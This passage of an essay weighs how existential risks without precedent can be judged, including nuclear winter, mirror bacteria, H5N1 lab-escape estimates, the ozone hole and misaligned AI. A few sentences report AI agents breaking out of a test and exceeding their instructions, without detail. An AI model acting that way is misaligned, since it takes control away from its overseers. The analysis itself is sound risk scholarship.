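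Thomas (2021), in *Doomsday and Objective Chance*, rejects the doomsday argument on the principle that beliefs should usually match known chances. On this view, an astronomer who knows from surveys that an asteroid has a 5 per cent chance of ending humanity should still put the chance at 5 per cent after working out how many people were born before her, since the asteroid's path does not depend on that number.

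## How much argument can establish without a precedent

We can learn little about the dangers of new technologies from humanity's long survival, so researchers have to judge those dangers from other evidence. The table compares the evidence they had when each of the seven mechanisms was new with the evidence they have now.

| Case | Grounds when first proposed | Later evidence | Change in standing | Steps still inferred |
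|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid impact | A guess in 1956, then excess iridium in 1980 | Shocked quartz, the Chicxulub crater, telescope surveys | Accepted as the trigger of a mass extinction, but very unlikely this century | Whether failed harvests would kill everyone |
| Supereruptions | Ash deposits and a rough match in date with a genetic bottleneck | Lake mud, archaeological sites, studies of droplet size | Eruptions look more frequent, and near-extinction at Toba looks doubtful | How far the climate would cool, and whether anyone would survive |
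| Nuclear winter | Calculations of smoke and sunlight | Oil-well fires, forest-fire smoke, better climate models | The climate's response is well supported, but the amount of soot is disputed | How cities would burn, and whether the last survivors would die |
| Physics accidents | Theoretical worries about fusion, strangelets, black holes and vacuum decay | Calculations of energy loss, the survival of the Moon and white dwarfs | Rejected | Whether the mechanism can exist at all |
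| Self-replicating nanomachines | An analogy with cells and a rough design | Limits from heat and distance, but no working machine | Neither built nor ruled out, and no longer a prominent worry | Whether a replicator could feed itself outdoors and overcome every defence |
| Mirror bacteria | Chemical symmetry and knowledge of ordinary bacteria | Growth on achiral food, tests of single mirror molecules | Now the subject of an international warning | Growth in the wild, infection of many species, the loss of every refuge |
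| Misaligned AI | General arguments about goals and power | Theorems, tests on language models, the attack on Hugging Face | Early steps have real examples, but the conclusion is disputed | Lasting loss of control, and extinction after it |

The strength of the initial evidence was a poor guide to whether a hypothesis would later gain support. De Laubenfels had no evidence for the asteroid impact he proposed, yet an impact is now the leading explanation for the end of the dinosaurs. Ambrose started from two solid findings, a huge eruption and a pattern in human DNA, but his proposed link between them has lost most of its support.

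### Demands for evidence and reasons for precaution

Sagan wrote in 1983 that apocalyptic predictions need "higher standards of evidence" than claims with less at stake, a passage Beard and colleagues quote at the start of their survey. Rowe and Beard (2018) recall in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments* that he also said on television that nobody can test theories about the end of the world by experiment, "or at least, not more than once". Sagan was arguing at the time that nuclear war could cause a nuclear winter, so he cannot have meant that people should worry only about what they have already seen. He evidently thought that a model tested on Mars and on volcanoes could meet his standard.

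Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, took a stricter view in their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. An insurer can justify a probability by counting past cases, and a physicist can sometimes derive one from theory. People may also trust a forecaster's personal judgement if earlier forecasts of the same kind came true. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that none of these methods works for extinction by AI, because there are no comparable past cases, no adequate theory and no record of similar forecasts to check. They wanted governments to choose policies that would be useful even if the risk were negligible.

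Cremer and Kemp (2021) argued in *Democratising Risk* that researchers give priority to speculative risks because people can tell a more complete story about them, while a danger with plenty of data, such as climate change, looks less deadly because the data limit what anyone can claim. They warned that a field looking for one hazard able to kill everybody "will end up writing science fiction". They also thought that a numerical estimate can make an author's hidden assumptions look objective. They proposed a threshold of plausibility that would require a scenario to fit existing knowledge before it received much money or attention.

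Bostrom argued in 2002 that trial and error cannot work for extinction, since nobody would be left to learn from the error. People therefore have to act on foresight, sometimes before they have direct evidence. *The Importance of Unknown Existential Risks* (MichaelDickens, 2020) quotes an interview in which Ord made a related point about nuclear weapons. People talked about them ending the world from 1945, but nobody described nuclear winter until 1982 and 1983. Ord did not think the early fears were "misguided", even though people had not yet found the right mechanism.

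He is right that a weapon so much more powerful than any before it gave people good reason to look for effects they had missed. But the example supports looking for such effects more than it supports believing that nuclear war would cause extinction. When scientists looked, they found that nuclear war could cause a worldwide famine, which some people would probably survive. Teller's fear that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere was also worth checking in 1942, and the calculation dispelled it.

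### What shows that something is possible

Something can be impossible even if you can imagine it clearly. You can imagine someone finding an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and you can also imagine someone proving that there is no such number. Mathematicians do not yet know whether such a number exists, but one of these two events is impossible.

An event is logically possible if describing it involves no contradiction, and physically possible if the laws of nature allow it. It is practically possible if someone or something could bring it about with the materials and time available. Al-Ghazali's test of coherence establishes only logical possibility. For example, a bomb that sets fire to the atmosphere is logically possible but physically impossible.

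When scientists write that they "cannot rule out" an outcome, they describe the limits of their knowledge. They may have studied the outcome closely and found nothing that would prevent it, or they may hardly have studied it at all. The biologists who warned about mirror bacteria had checked whether limited food, predators or immune systems would stop the bacteria, so the phrase means more coming from them than from someone who had only thought of the idea.

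A claim that something is physically possible needs evidence beyond our ability to imagine it. The best evidence is a natural example that matches the claim. Bacteria prove that a molecular machine can copy itself, but not that one could consume the whole biosphere. Similarly, human brains show that matter can think, but not that a more capable machine would take resources from people.

A design that uses only known physical laws, such as Tsiolkovsky's design for space rockets, can also show that something is possible, but only for the parts the designer has worked out. Drexler worked out a factory, but not a machine that could survive outdoors.

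Researchers can also measure the parts of a mechanism separately. They have measured how strongly soot absorbs light and how well *E. coli* grows on achiral food. The remaining uncertainty is mostly about how the parts combine. For instance, a laboratory fire cannot show how high smoke from a burning city would rise. Researchers have now observed AI agents breaking out of a test, but the case for the later steps towards extinction still depends on general arguments, which critics such as Thorstad and Gallow think are weak.

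People can also be too quick to call something impossible. Beard and colleagues describe unpublished work by David Manheim, who asked infectious disease specialists about a natural disease that kills a billion people. Many said this could never happen. He asked them for a fundamental reason why not, then had them think through what properties such a disease would need. Only one still called it impossible, now on the grounds that public health measures would always stop it. The others may have changed their answers partly because he kept pressing them, but their first answers seem to have rested more on the strangeness of the idea than on any known obstacle.

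Sceptics are right that a scenario doesn't deserve much weight just because someone can describe it. But a good argument that it is possible does justify an inquiry, which usually takes little effort. For example, it took only three physicists to write the report on whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere.

### Long chains and good stories

A sceptic can make almost any danger look tiny by dividing it into enough steps. If each of ten steps has an 80 per cent chance of happening, given the ones before it, the total probability is about 11 per cent. If the sceptic then splits each step in two and keeps using 80 per cent out of caution, the estimate falls to about 1 per cent, although the danger is the same.

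Correlation between the steps can matter even more. Suppose that five steps each have a 10 per cent chance. Treated as independent, they give

0.1⁵ = 0.00001

or 1 in 100,000. Now suppose that all five depend on one unknown fact. There is a 10 per cent chance that this fact is true, in which case each step has a 90 per cent chance of happening. If it is false, each step has a chance of about 1.1 per cent. Each step considered alone still has a 10 per cent chance, but the chance of all five is now about

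0.1 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.06

or 1 in 17, nearly 6,000 times as high. The mismatch in handedness could play this part for mirror bacteria.

The product also covers only one route. To include others, engineers use a fault tree, a diagram that starts from the failure and branches backwards through the ways it could happen. They multiply probabilities where several things must all go wrong. Where any one would be enough, they add the probabilities and correct for overlap. Beard and colleagues prefer a more flexible diagram called a Bayesian network, because it can represent dependence between steps. In 2020 they knew of nobody who had used one to study existential risk directly. A Bayesian network needs a probability for every link, and where evidence is scarce the result depends heavily on the modeller's starting probabilities.

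Detail can make people overestimate how likely a scenario is. A detailed story often feels more believable than a bare statement, but each added detail makes it less probable, or at best leaves its probability unchanged, because more things have to be true. In 2002 Bostrom described a related error, which he called good-story bias. If films and novels shape our sense of what is realistic, we will overestimate the probability of scenarios that make good entertainment. He observed that few people would enjoy a film in which humanity suddenly dies out without warning, although this could be more likely than a war in which heroes defeat an army of robots.

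Good-story bias is a reason to be skeptical of the grey goo scenario, which became famous partly through a thriller, and equally a reason to look harder at dull dangers. But we can't use it to determine which scenarios are false. The asteroid impact that ended the Cretaceous makes an excellent story, and its crater is evidence that it happened.

To guard against both errors, a researcher can estimate the probability of the broad outcome separately from the probabilities of particular paths to it, and then compare the two. If someone puts the chance of losing control of AI at 20 per cent but can describe only paths that add up to 1 per cent, either the list of paths is badly incomplete or the first number is too high, though the comparison alone isn't enough to determine which.

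### One model and two estimates

The H5N1 bird flu virus rarely spreads between people. Several laboratories, including Ron Fouchier's at the Erasmus Medical Centre in Rotterdam, altered it until it could pass between ferrets through the air. They wanted to learn which changes might let it start a pandemic. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, concluded that such research was too dangerous. According to Undark, they estimated that a single laboratory had a 0.01 to 0.1 per cent chance each year of causing a pandemic, and that the pandemic would kill between 20 million and 1.6 billion people, which is far short of extinction.

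A month later Fouchier, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, used the same two-step model:

P(outbreak) = P(infection in the laboratory) × P(spread, given an infection)

He calculated that his laboratory would cause an outbreak less than once in 33 billion years. The two estimates differ by a factor of about 40 million because they use different inputs.

| Input | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier | Contribution to the gap |
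|---|---|---|---|
| Infections per laboratory per year, before special precautions | 1 in 500 | Under 1 in 7,000, with ten workers | 14 times |
| Sealed cabinets, training and work in pairs | No reduction | Cut to a tenth | 10 times |
| Vaccination of staff | No reduction | Cut to 35 per cent | 3 times |
| Antiviral drugs after exposure | No reduction | Cut to a fifth | 5 times |
| Chance that an infection spreads | 5 to 60 per cent | Same starting range | None |
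| Less virus shed by treated staff | No reduction | Cut to a hundredth | 100 times |
| Quarantine | No reduction | Cut to a hundredth | 100 times |
| Virus adapted to ferrets, not humans | No reduction | Cut to a half | 2 times |

The different infection rates come from the same American records for 2004 to 2010, which list four infections in high-containment laboratories over 2,044 laboratory-years. Fouchier pointed out that none of the four involved a virus, so he used a rate of less than one infection per 70,000 person-years, counting everyone with access to the laboratories.

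Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in their *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, argued that a record with no cases does not show that the rate is close to zero. The usual statistical upper limit is 3 divided by the number of years observed, because that rate would give a 5 per cent chance of seeing no cases. Here it is 3/2,044, or about 0.15 per cent a year, close to their own figure of 0.2 per cent. Many people with access to a laboratory also spend little time in it. At one American research institute, staff had three known infections in 634,500 hours of high-containment work. That is about 1 per cent for each 2,000-hour working year, more than 600 times Fouchier's starting rate.

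Lipsitch and Inglesby also disputed the later reductions. Fouchier acknowledged that he had no measurement to support his factor of ten for better equipment and training. Many staff in the American records already had vaccines and prompt treatment, so a further reduction for these would count the same protection twice. Based on clinical studies, Lipsitch and Inglesby thought that vaccination and drugs would make an infected worker five to eight times less infectious, not a hundred times. Quarantine also works only if somebody notices the infection.

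This last objection weakens Fouchier's estimate the most. Suppose that one infection in a hundred goes unnoticed, so that nobody treats or isolates the worker. Even with his infection rate of one in a million per laboratory-year and his allowance for ferret adaptation, the unnoticed infections alone would make an outbreak a hundred times as likely as he calculated. The probability would still be tiny, but most of it would come from a route that his calculation left out. In three incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, workers removed dangerous material from secure laboratories, mistakenly believing it was harmless. The precautions in the original laboratory could not protect the people who received it.

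Fouchier also noted that nobody had recorded an infection in a decade of such transmission studies. This is weak evidence that the risk was low, because ten laboratories working for ten years at Lipsitch and Inglesby's rate would still have had an 82 per cent chance of no infections. He was right that his laboratory was safer than an ordinary one, and Lipsitch and Inglesby agreed that an assessment should allow for this. The true risk was probably below their figure, but they gave good reasons to think it was far above his. His figure is also so small that the chance of a flaw in the argument behind it matters more than the calculated risk.

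Fouchier had earlier called his creation "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". The argument about ferrets affected the benefits of the research as well as its danger. If an altered virus spreads less well in people, an escape is less likely to cause a pandemic, but the experiment is also a worse guide to which wild viruses threaten us. Lipsitch and Inglesby considered a hypothetical case in which a quarter of the altered strains were dangerous to people. The risk would then be a quarter as large, but three out of four warnings based on the research would be false alarms.

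The US government paused new funding for experiments of this kind in October 2014, before either estimate appeared. It lifted the pause in December 2017, after setting criteria for deciding which projects to fund, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*.

### Where 67 published estimates came from

The influenza researchers had laboratory records to argue about. But when Beard and colleagues reviewed 67 published estimates for 13 kinds of hazard, they found that 45 per cent of the sources, including every one on AI, relied at least partly on opinion, without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument. Many researchers studying asteroids, volcanoes and pandemics had instead counted past events or adapted existing scientific models.

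The survey dates from 2020, before most experiments on AI systems that plan and act, but nobody has a reliable way to turn the results of those experiments into a probability of extinction.

Beard and colleagues judged each method by its rigour, its treatment of uncertainty, how easily small research groups could use it and how useful its results were. No method did well on all four. They rated general arguments such as the doomsday argument very low on everything except ease of use. Large scientific models did best on the other three criteria, but few groups have the skill and money to adapt them. The ratings are themselves informal expert opinion.

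They thought researchers seldom collected opinion well, though they did not object to its use. A few hours of training can teach most people to judge how uncertain they are, but few who published estimates said they had done any. Combining independent answers can also cancel out individual errors, but surveys often take place at conferences, where participants influence one another.

Averaging experts' answers to each question separately can also distort the total risk. Suppose that three experts estimate the chance that someone builds a superintelligent machine, and the chance that it would then cause extinction. One answers 90 per cent and 1 per cent, another 50 and 50, and the last 1 and 90. The median answer to each question is 50 per cent, and multiplying the two medians gives a total risk of 25 per cent. But multiplying each expert's own answers gives totals of 0.9, 25 and 0.9 per cent,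 with a median of 0.9 per cent.

Beard and colleagues recommended the Delphi technique, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. This can expose a bad argument or a forgotten fact, but it can't give the experts a track record of predicting human extinction, because humanity has never gone extinct. Even the best forecasters in one large project did much worse on events more than a year away. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore right that a careful survey can record what experts believe about extinction by AI without showing that they are good at predicting it.

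Ord gave another reason for caution, also quoted by MichaelDickens. People who first learned about asteroids might have thought them a very plausible cause of extinction, until they considered that humanity had lasted 2,000 centuries without such a disaster. New technologies have no comparable record that could lower a first estimate. In 2020 Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe within a century at about 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war and 1 in 10 for misaligned AI. He also called AI "the most speculative case for a major risk" in his book, as Cremer and Kemp point out. AI may really be a hundred times as dangerous as nuclear war, or its estimate may be higher partly because there has been so little evidence that could lower it.

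### Evidence and the cost of being wrong

Some of these disagreements are about evidence and should narrow as results come in. Better records could show how often laboratory infections go unnoticed. Growing ordinary bacteria on mirror nutrients could support or weaken the warning about mirror bacteria. More realistic tests could show how often AI agents exceed their instructions.

Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same evidence. Rowe and Beard cite an estimate, made with 90 per cent confidence, that the annual chance of accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia lies between 0.001 and 7 per cent. They think the high upper end is a reason to pay more attention, though they say some readers would dismiss so wide a range as ignorance. Their reasoning is sensible for nuclear war, where the weapons exist and there have been near misses, but less convincing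 for a danger whose upper end is high only because nobody has examined it.

Whether to act depends on a comparison. A precaution is worth its cost, on average, if

Δp × L > C

where Δp is the amount by which it lowers the chance of disaster, L is the loss if the disaster happens and C is the cost of the precaution. Not making mirror bacteria costs little, so even a small Δp can justify it. Stopping all work on advanced AI would cost far more, and would need a correspondingly larger reduction in risk.

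Lipsitch and Inglesby wrote that Fouchier's arbitrary factors broke the "rules of caution" for hazards with grave consequences. Sagan also started from the high stakes, but concluded that predictions of apocalypse need stronger evidence than other claims, which seems to conflict with those rules. The two are compatible if Sagan's standard applies to beliefs and the rules of caution apply to actions. Someone can be unconvinced that a disaster is likely and still support a cheap measure against it.

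Narayanan and Kapoor distrust the published probabilities, as do Cremer and Kemp, but the two pairs disagree about policy. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restricting AI development on the basis of such estimates. Cremer and Kemp ask why researchers who fear a technology so rarely propose to stop it. They object more to precautions that concentrate power, such as a scheme Bostrom discussed in which everyone would wear cameras and microphones to prevent the misuse of future inventions. They argue that governments often keep emergency powers after the emergency has passed, so a precaution can itself become a disaster.

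The size of L is partly a moral question. If only the eight billion people now alive count, a precaution with a downside equivalent to 1,000 deaths is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 1 in 8 million. Bostrom also counts people who might live later. Cremer and Kemp cite a low estimate of 10¹⁶ such people if humanity stays on Earth, which reduces the threshold to 1 in 10 trillion.

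Nobody can estimate the risk from an unprecedented event to within 1 in 10 trillion. When the probabilities considered are that small, almost any story could justify almost any expense. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after an imaginary thief who promises Pascal an enormous reward in exchange for his wallet. The promise is almost certainly false, but a large enough reward makes the expected gain exceed the loss. A precaution against such a risk could also cause a catastrophe in some way that is just as hard to rule out, and nobody could tell which chance was greater.

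## Mechanisms that nobody has yet described

Researchers can argue about the probability of a danger only after somebody has thought of it. Companies sold chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, for about forty years before anyone realised that they could destroy ozone. Ozone in the stratosphere absorbs the Sun's most harmful ultraviolet light, so the danger was worldwide. Chemists then used laboratory measurements to predict part of the damage, but they missed the reactions that would do the most harm.

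### A gas that nothing removed

In 1971 James Lovelock measured one of the CFCs in the air between England and Antarctica. The atmosphere seemed to contain roughly as much of it as industry had ever made. Rowland's *Nobel Lecture in Chemistry* (1995) describes how this led him to ask where the gas would eventually go. He and Mario Molina, who joined his laboratory in California in 1973, checked the usual ways gases leave the lower atmosphere. Sunlight breaks up some gases, rain dissolves others, and most of the rest oxidise, but none of this happens to CFCs. The molecules would drift for decades until they rose to 25 or 30 kilometres, above most of the ozone, where ultraviolet light would split them and release chlorine atoms.

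Chemists had already measured how fast chlorine reacts with the other gases at that height:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom destroys an ozone molecule in the first reaction and emerges unchanged from the second, so it can destroy another. Rowland estimated that each chlorine atom removes about 100,000 ozone molecules. He and Molina published the calculation in 1974. A year later, balloons collected air samples in which the CFC became scarcer with height, as they had predicted.

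Chemists expected ozone to decline gradually, mostly above 25 kilometres. Lower in the stratosphere, where most of the ozone is, chlorine soon ends up in hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate, which do not destroy ozone.

### The hole over Antarctica

In May 1985 Joe Farman and his colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that much of the ozone above their station at Halley Bay was disappearing every spring. Rowland called this the greatest surprise in the whole story. At sea-level pressure, the October ozone there would have made a layer about 3 millimetres thick in the 1960s, but less than 2 millimetres thick by 1984.

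It took about two years to find the main cause. Crutzen (2004), in *The Ozone Hole*, lists five conditions that all have to hold.

1. The air must be colder than about −80 °C, so that particles of ice and nitric acid form. This also removes the nitrogen oxides that would otherwise lock up the chlorine.
2. Hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate, which do not react with each other as gases, must meet on the surface of these particles and release chlorine molecules.
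3. Sunlight must return after the polar night and split those molecules into atoms.
4. The atoms must start a different chain of reactions, in which two ClO molecules combine. This chain works where loose oxygen atoms are rare.
5. Winds circling the pole must trap the air while more active chlorine sinks into it from above.

Because two ClO molecules have to meet, the rate of ozone loss grows with the square of their concentration. The stratosphere held about six times its natural amount of chlorine, so this route destroyed ozone about 36 (6²) times as fast as it would have naturally.

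Crutzen was not surprised that nobody had predicted such a combination. But Molina and Rowland had identified a gap in their calculation. They included only reactions between gases, and noted in 1974 that essentially nothing was known about how chlorine might react on particles in the stratosphere.

The Japanese scientist Chubachi recorded extremely low ozone at another Antarctic station in 1982, but according to NOAA's *Defining the Threat to the Ozone Layer*, scientists saw the full significance of this measurement only after the British paper. The British team's record went back to the 1950s, which made the decline hard to mistake for a single unusual year.

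Some researchers suggested natural causes, such as colder air, but the cooling turned out to follow the ozone loss. The best evidence that chlorine was responsible came from a research aircraft in 1987. On 23 August, just after sunlight returned, its instruments measured high levels of ClO and nearly normal ozone. By 16 September about two-thirds of the ozone had gone, and ozone was lowest where ClO was highest.

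Atom for atom, bromine is almost a hundred times as destructive to ozone as chlorine, and it doesn't need the polar clouds. Crutzen (1995), in *My Life with O3, NOx and Other YZOxs*, argued that if manufacturers had chosen bromine compounds instead of CFCs, there might have been an ozone hole everywhere and in every season by the 1970s, before chemists knew enough to explain it. This is a strong argument that luck played a part in avoiding this outcome, but it does not show that everyone would have died, because people could have covered their skin and grown some food under glass, which blocks most of the harmful light.

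In the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, governments agreed to halve CFC production by the end of the century, and they later agreed to phase it out completely. The UN's weather agency ranks the 2025 Antarctic ozone hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992 (WMO, 2026). Weather affects the hole in any single year, but the treaty has stopped chlorine from building up in the atmosphere.

### Do the newest dangers look the worst?

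In *The Precipice*, Ord imagines asking the scientists of 1930 to list the threats of the next hundred years. They would have missed most of the threats in his book. In 1930 nobody had built a computer, physicists would not discover nuclear fission until 1938, and genetic engineering was decades away. Even experts close to a discovery can fail to see what follows from it. The EA Forum's *Unknown existential risk* notes that when Leo Szilard conceived of a nuclear chain reaction, other physicists dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms. The first atomic bombs were built just over a decade later.

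Michael Dickens built on Ord's example in his 2020 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. He noted that Ord's estimates of risk over the next century are higher for newer dangers: 1 in 10,000 for supereruptions, 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and 1 in 10 for misaligned AI. He argued that if the most recently discovered risks are the largest, those discovered later may be larger still. Dickens was no more than 50 per cent confident in this argument.

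The pattern follows how long a danger has existed more closely than when people discovered it. People feared nuclear weapons long before they took asteroid impacts seriously, yet Ord's estimate for asteroids and comets is a thousand times smaller than his estimate for nuclear war. His large estimates are all for things people make. That is a reason to worry about future inventions, but not about unnoticed natural hazards, since humanity's long survival limits how high the risk from those could plausibly be.

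Dickens also considered Ord's point that new risks may look large only because there is no track record yet to lower the estimates, but he was not persuaded. He argued that modern technology makes most of history a poor comparison, and that the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war more than once. Those near misses are good evidence about nuclear war, but they do little to support the much higher estimates for AI and engineered disease.

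A reader of the essay added that some early fears about nuclear weapons proved unfounded. Teller's idea that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere was also once a newly discovered danger. Anyone who counts only the discoveries that still look serious will overestimate how serious the next one is likely to be.

Another reader suggested that few risks may be truly unknown, because the categories on Ord's list are already broad. Mirror bacteria, for instance, could fall under engineered disease. But people can recognize a category of risk without knowing all the mechanisms it includes. Nuclear war was widely recognized as a risk for almost forty years before anyone calculated that it could cause a nuclear winter. Until then, people who built shelters against blast and fallout had no particular reason to store food for several failed harvests.

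### Putting a number on the unforeseen

Ord estimated a 1 in 30 chance that some unforeseen human-made danger will cause an existential catastrophe this century. In 2015 Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong had estimated a 0.1 per cent chance of such a catastrophe from "unknown consequences", about a thirtieth of Ord's figure. Dickens found hardly any other published estimates.

Both numbers are personal judgements, since nobody can count dangers that are still unknown. Ord based his partly on how much the scientists of 1930 would have missed. He has said that his estimate would have been higher if he did not expect people to protect themselves better by the time new dangers appear. Pamlin and Armstrong's figure is easiest to understand in comparison with their other estimates, since they thought unknown consequences ten times as likely to cause such a catastrophe as either synthetic biology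 or nanotechnology.

Ord roughly agrees with Pamlin and Armstrong about how unknown dangers compare with nuclear war, and disagrees with them mainly about how dangerous the century is overall. His figure for unforeseen dangers is 33 times his figure for nuclear war, and theirs is 20 times their own figure for nuclear war. But their agreement is weak evidence, because people who write about the same risks tend to read the same arguments.

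### Starting from what people need

Researchers can look for new mechanisms by starting from human needs instead of known hazards. *Classifying global catastrophic risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) proposed describing any scenario by the critical systems it would damage, how the damage would spread around the world, and the failures that would prevent people from stopping it. Researchers can then look for combinations of these that nobody has studied.

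The history of CFCs shows how such a search might have worked in 1970. The ozone layer is a critical system because it protects plants, plankton and people from ultraviolet light. The search would then consider how a threat to it could spread. A gas that survives for decades will reach every country, whoever releases it, because air takes only about 15 months on average to pass between the northern and southern hemispheres. Factories and consumers in the north released about 95 per cent of one common CFC, but its concentration in the south was only about 10 per cent lower.

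The last question is why nobody would stop the damage. CFCs did no obvious harm to the people using them, no single country could solve the problem, and gas already in the air would go on destroying ozone for decades after production ended. A researcher could have made a short list of long-lived industrial gases and asked a chemist what each would do in the stratosphere. Rowland did something close to this, although he started from curiosity about one gas.

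The search would probably still have missed the Antarctic hole, because nobody knew about the reactions on ice. It also works only for systems that people know they depend on, so nobody could have listed the ozone layer before physicists discovered it in 1913. A danger may also come from the way several systems interact, which is the subject of *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, by Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues.

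A broader list has a different drawback, because its entries are too vague to help anyone find a cause or judge its probability. Dickens tried to write a complete list and gave up after about a dozen categories, such as molecules that stop cells from working or a worldwide loss of the desire to have children, although he could easily think of more.

### Asking specialists what is coming

In a horizon scan, organisers ask specialists to look for early signs of developments that few people have noticed. Typically, each participant submits several topics, and everyone scores all the topics privately. The group then meets to discuss the highest-scoring topics and scores them again. William Sutherland, who helped write the 2018 classification, has run yearly scans like this for wildlife conservation.

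A scan can combine knowledge that no single participant has, but averaging the scores can hide the most valuable ones. Suppose that 25 people score topics from 0 to 100. One of them understands a new danger and gives it 100, while the other 24 have never heard of it and give it 10. The new danger averages 13.6, well below a familiar topic that everyone scores at 30. Organisers can reduce this problem by letting each participant choose one topic for discussion, whatever its score.

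Organisers also have to invite the right people. Rowland admits that neither he nor Molina had significant experience of atmospheric chemistry when they began. An organiser looking for experts on the ozone layer in 1973 might well have left both out. No group of participants could have identified the Antarctic reactions through discussion alone, because that required new experiments.

### Reasoning about inventions in general

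Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis (2019) concerns inventions that nobody can yet name. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey, but there may be a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. He hypothesises that if technological development continues, it will eventually make devastation extremely likely, unless countries become much better at preventing crime and cooperating with each other.

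Bostrom describes several ways a new technology could cause a catastrophe. It might let a small group do enormous damage, or give a government an advantage if it strikes first. It might give millions of people a reason to each do a little harm, as when people bought spray cans that released ozone-damaging gases. Or an experiment might go wrong and destroy everything, as some people feared particle colliders would.

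For the small group, he imagines that anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through metal between two sheets of glass. Real bombs need uranium or plutonium that is very hard to produce, but physicists could not have known that before they did the research. If each owner of such a weapon independently had a one in ten million chance of using it, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 in 10,000 with a thousand owners and 63 per cent with ten million. The danger therefore depends on how easy a technology is to obtain as well as how destructive it is. Researchers can watch for destructive techniques that are becoming easier to obtain without knowing what the next one will be.

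Showing that the urn contains a black ball is much harder. Suppose people have drawn a thousand important inventions without finding one. By the usual statistical limit, the chance per draw could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, which would make a black ball 95 per cent likely within the next thousand draws. It could also be 1 in 100,000, which would make one about 1 per cent likely. The record is consistent with both, and it may be a poor guide to later inventions because they may be more powerful.

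The hypothesis leaves out natural hazards and also covers disasters far short of extinction. Bostrom counts the death of 15 per cent of the world's population as devastation. Of the dangers he describes, only the experiment that destroys the planet would clearly kill everyone.
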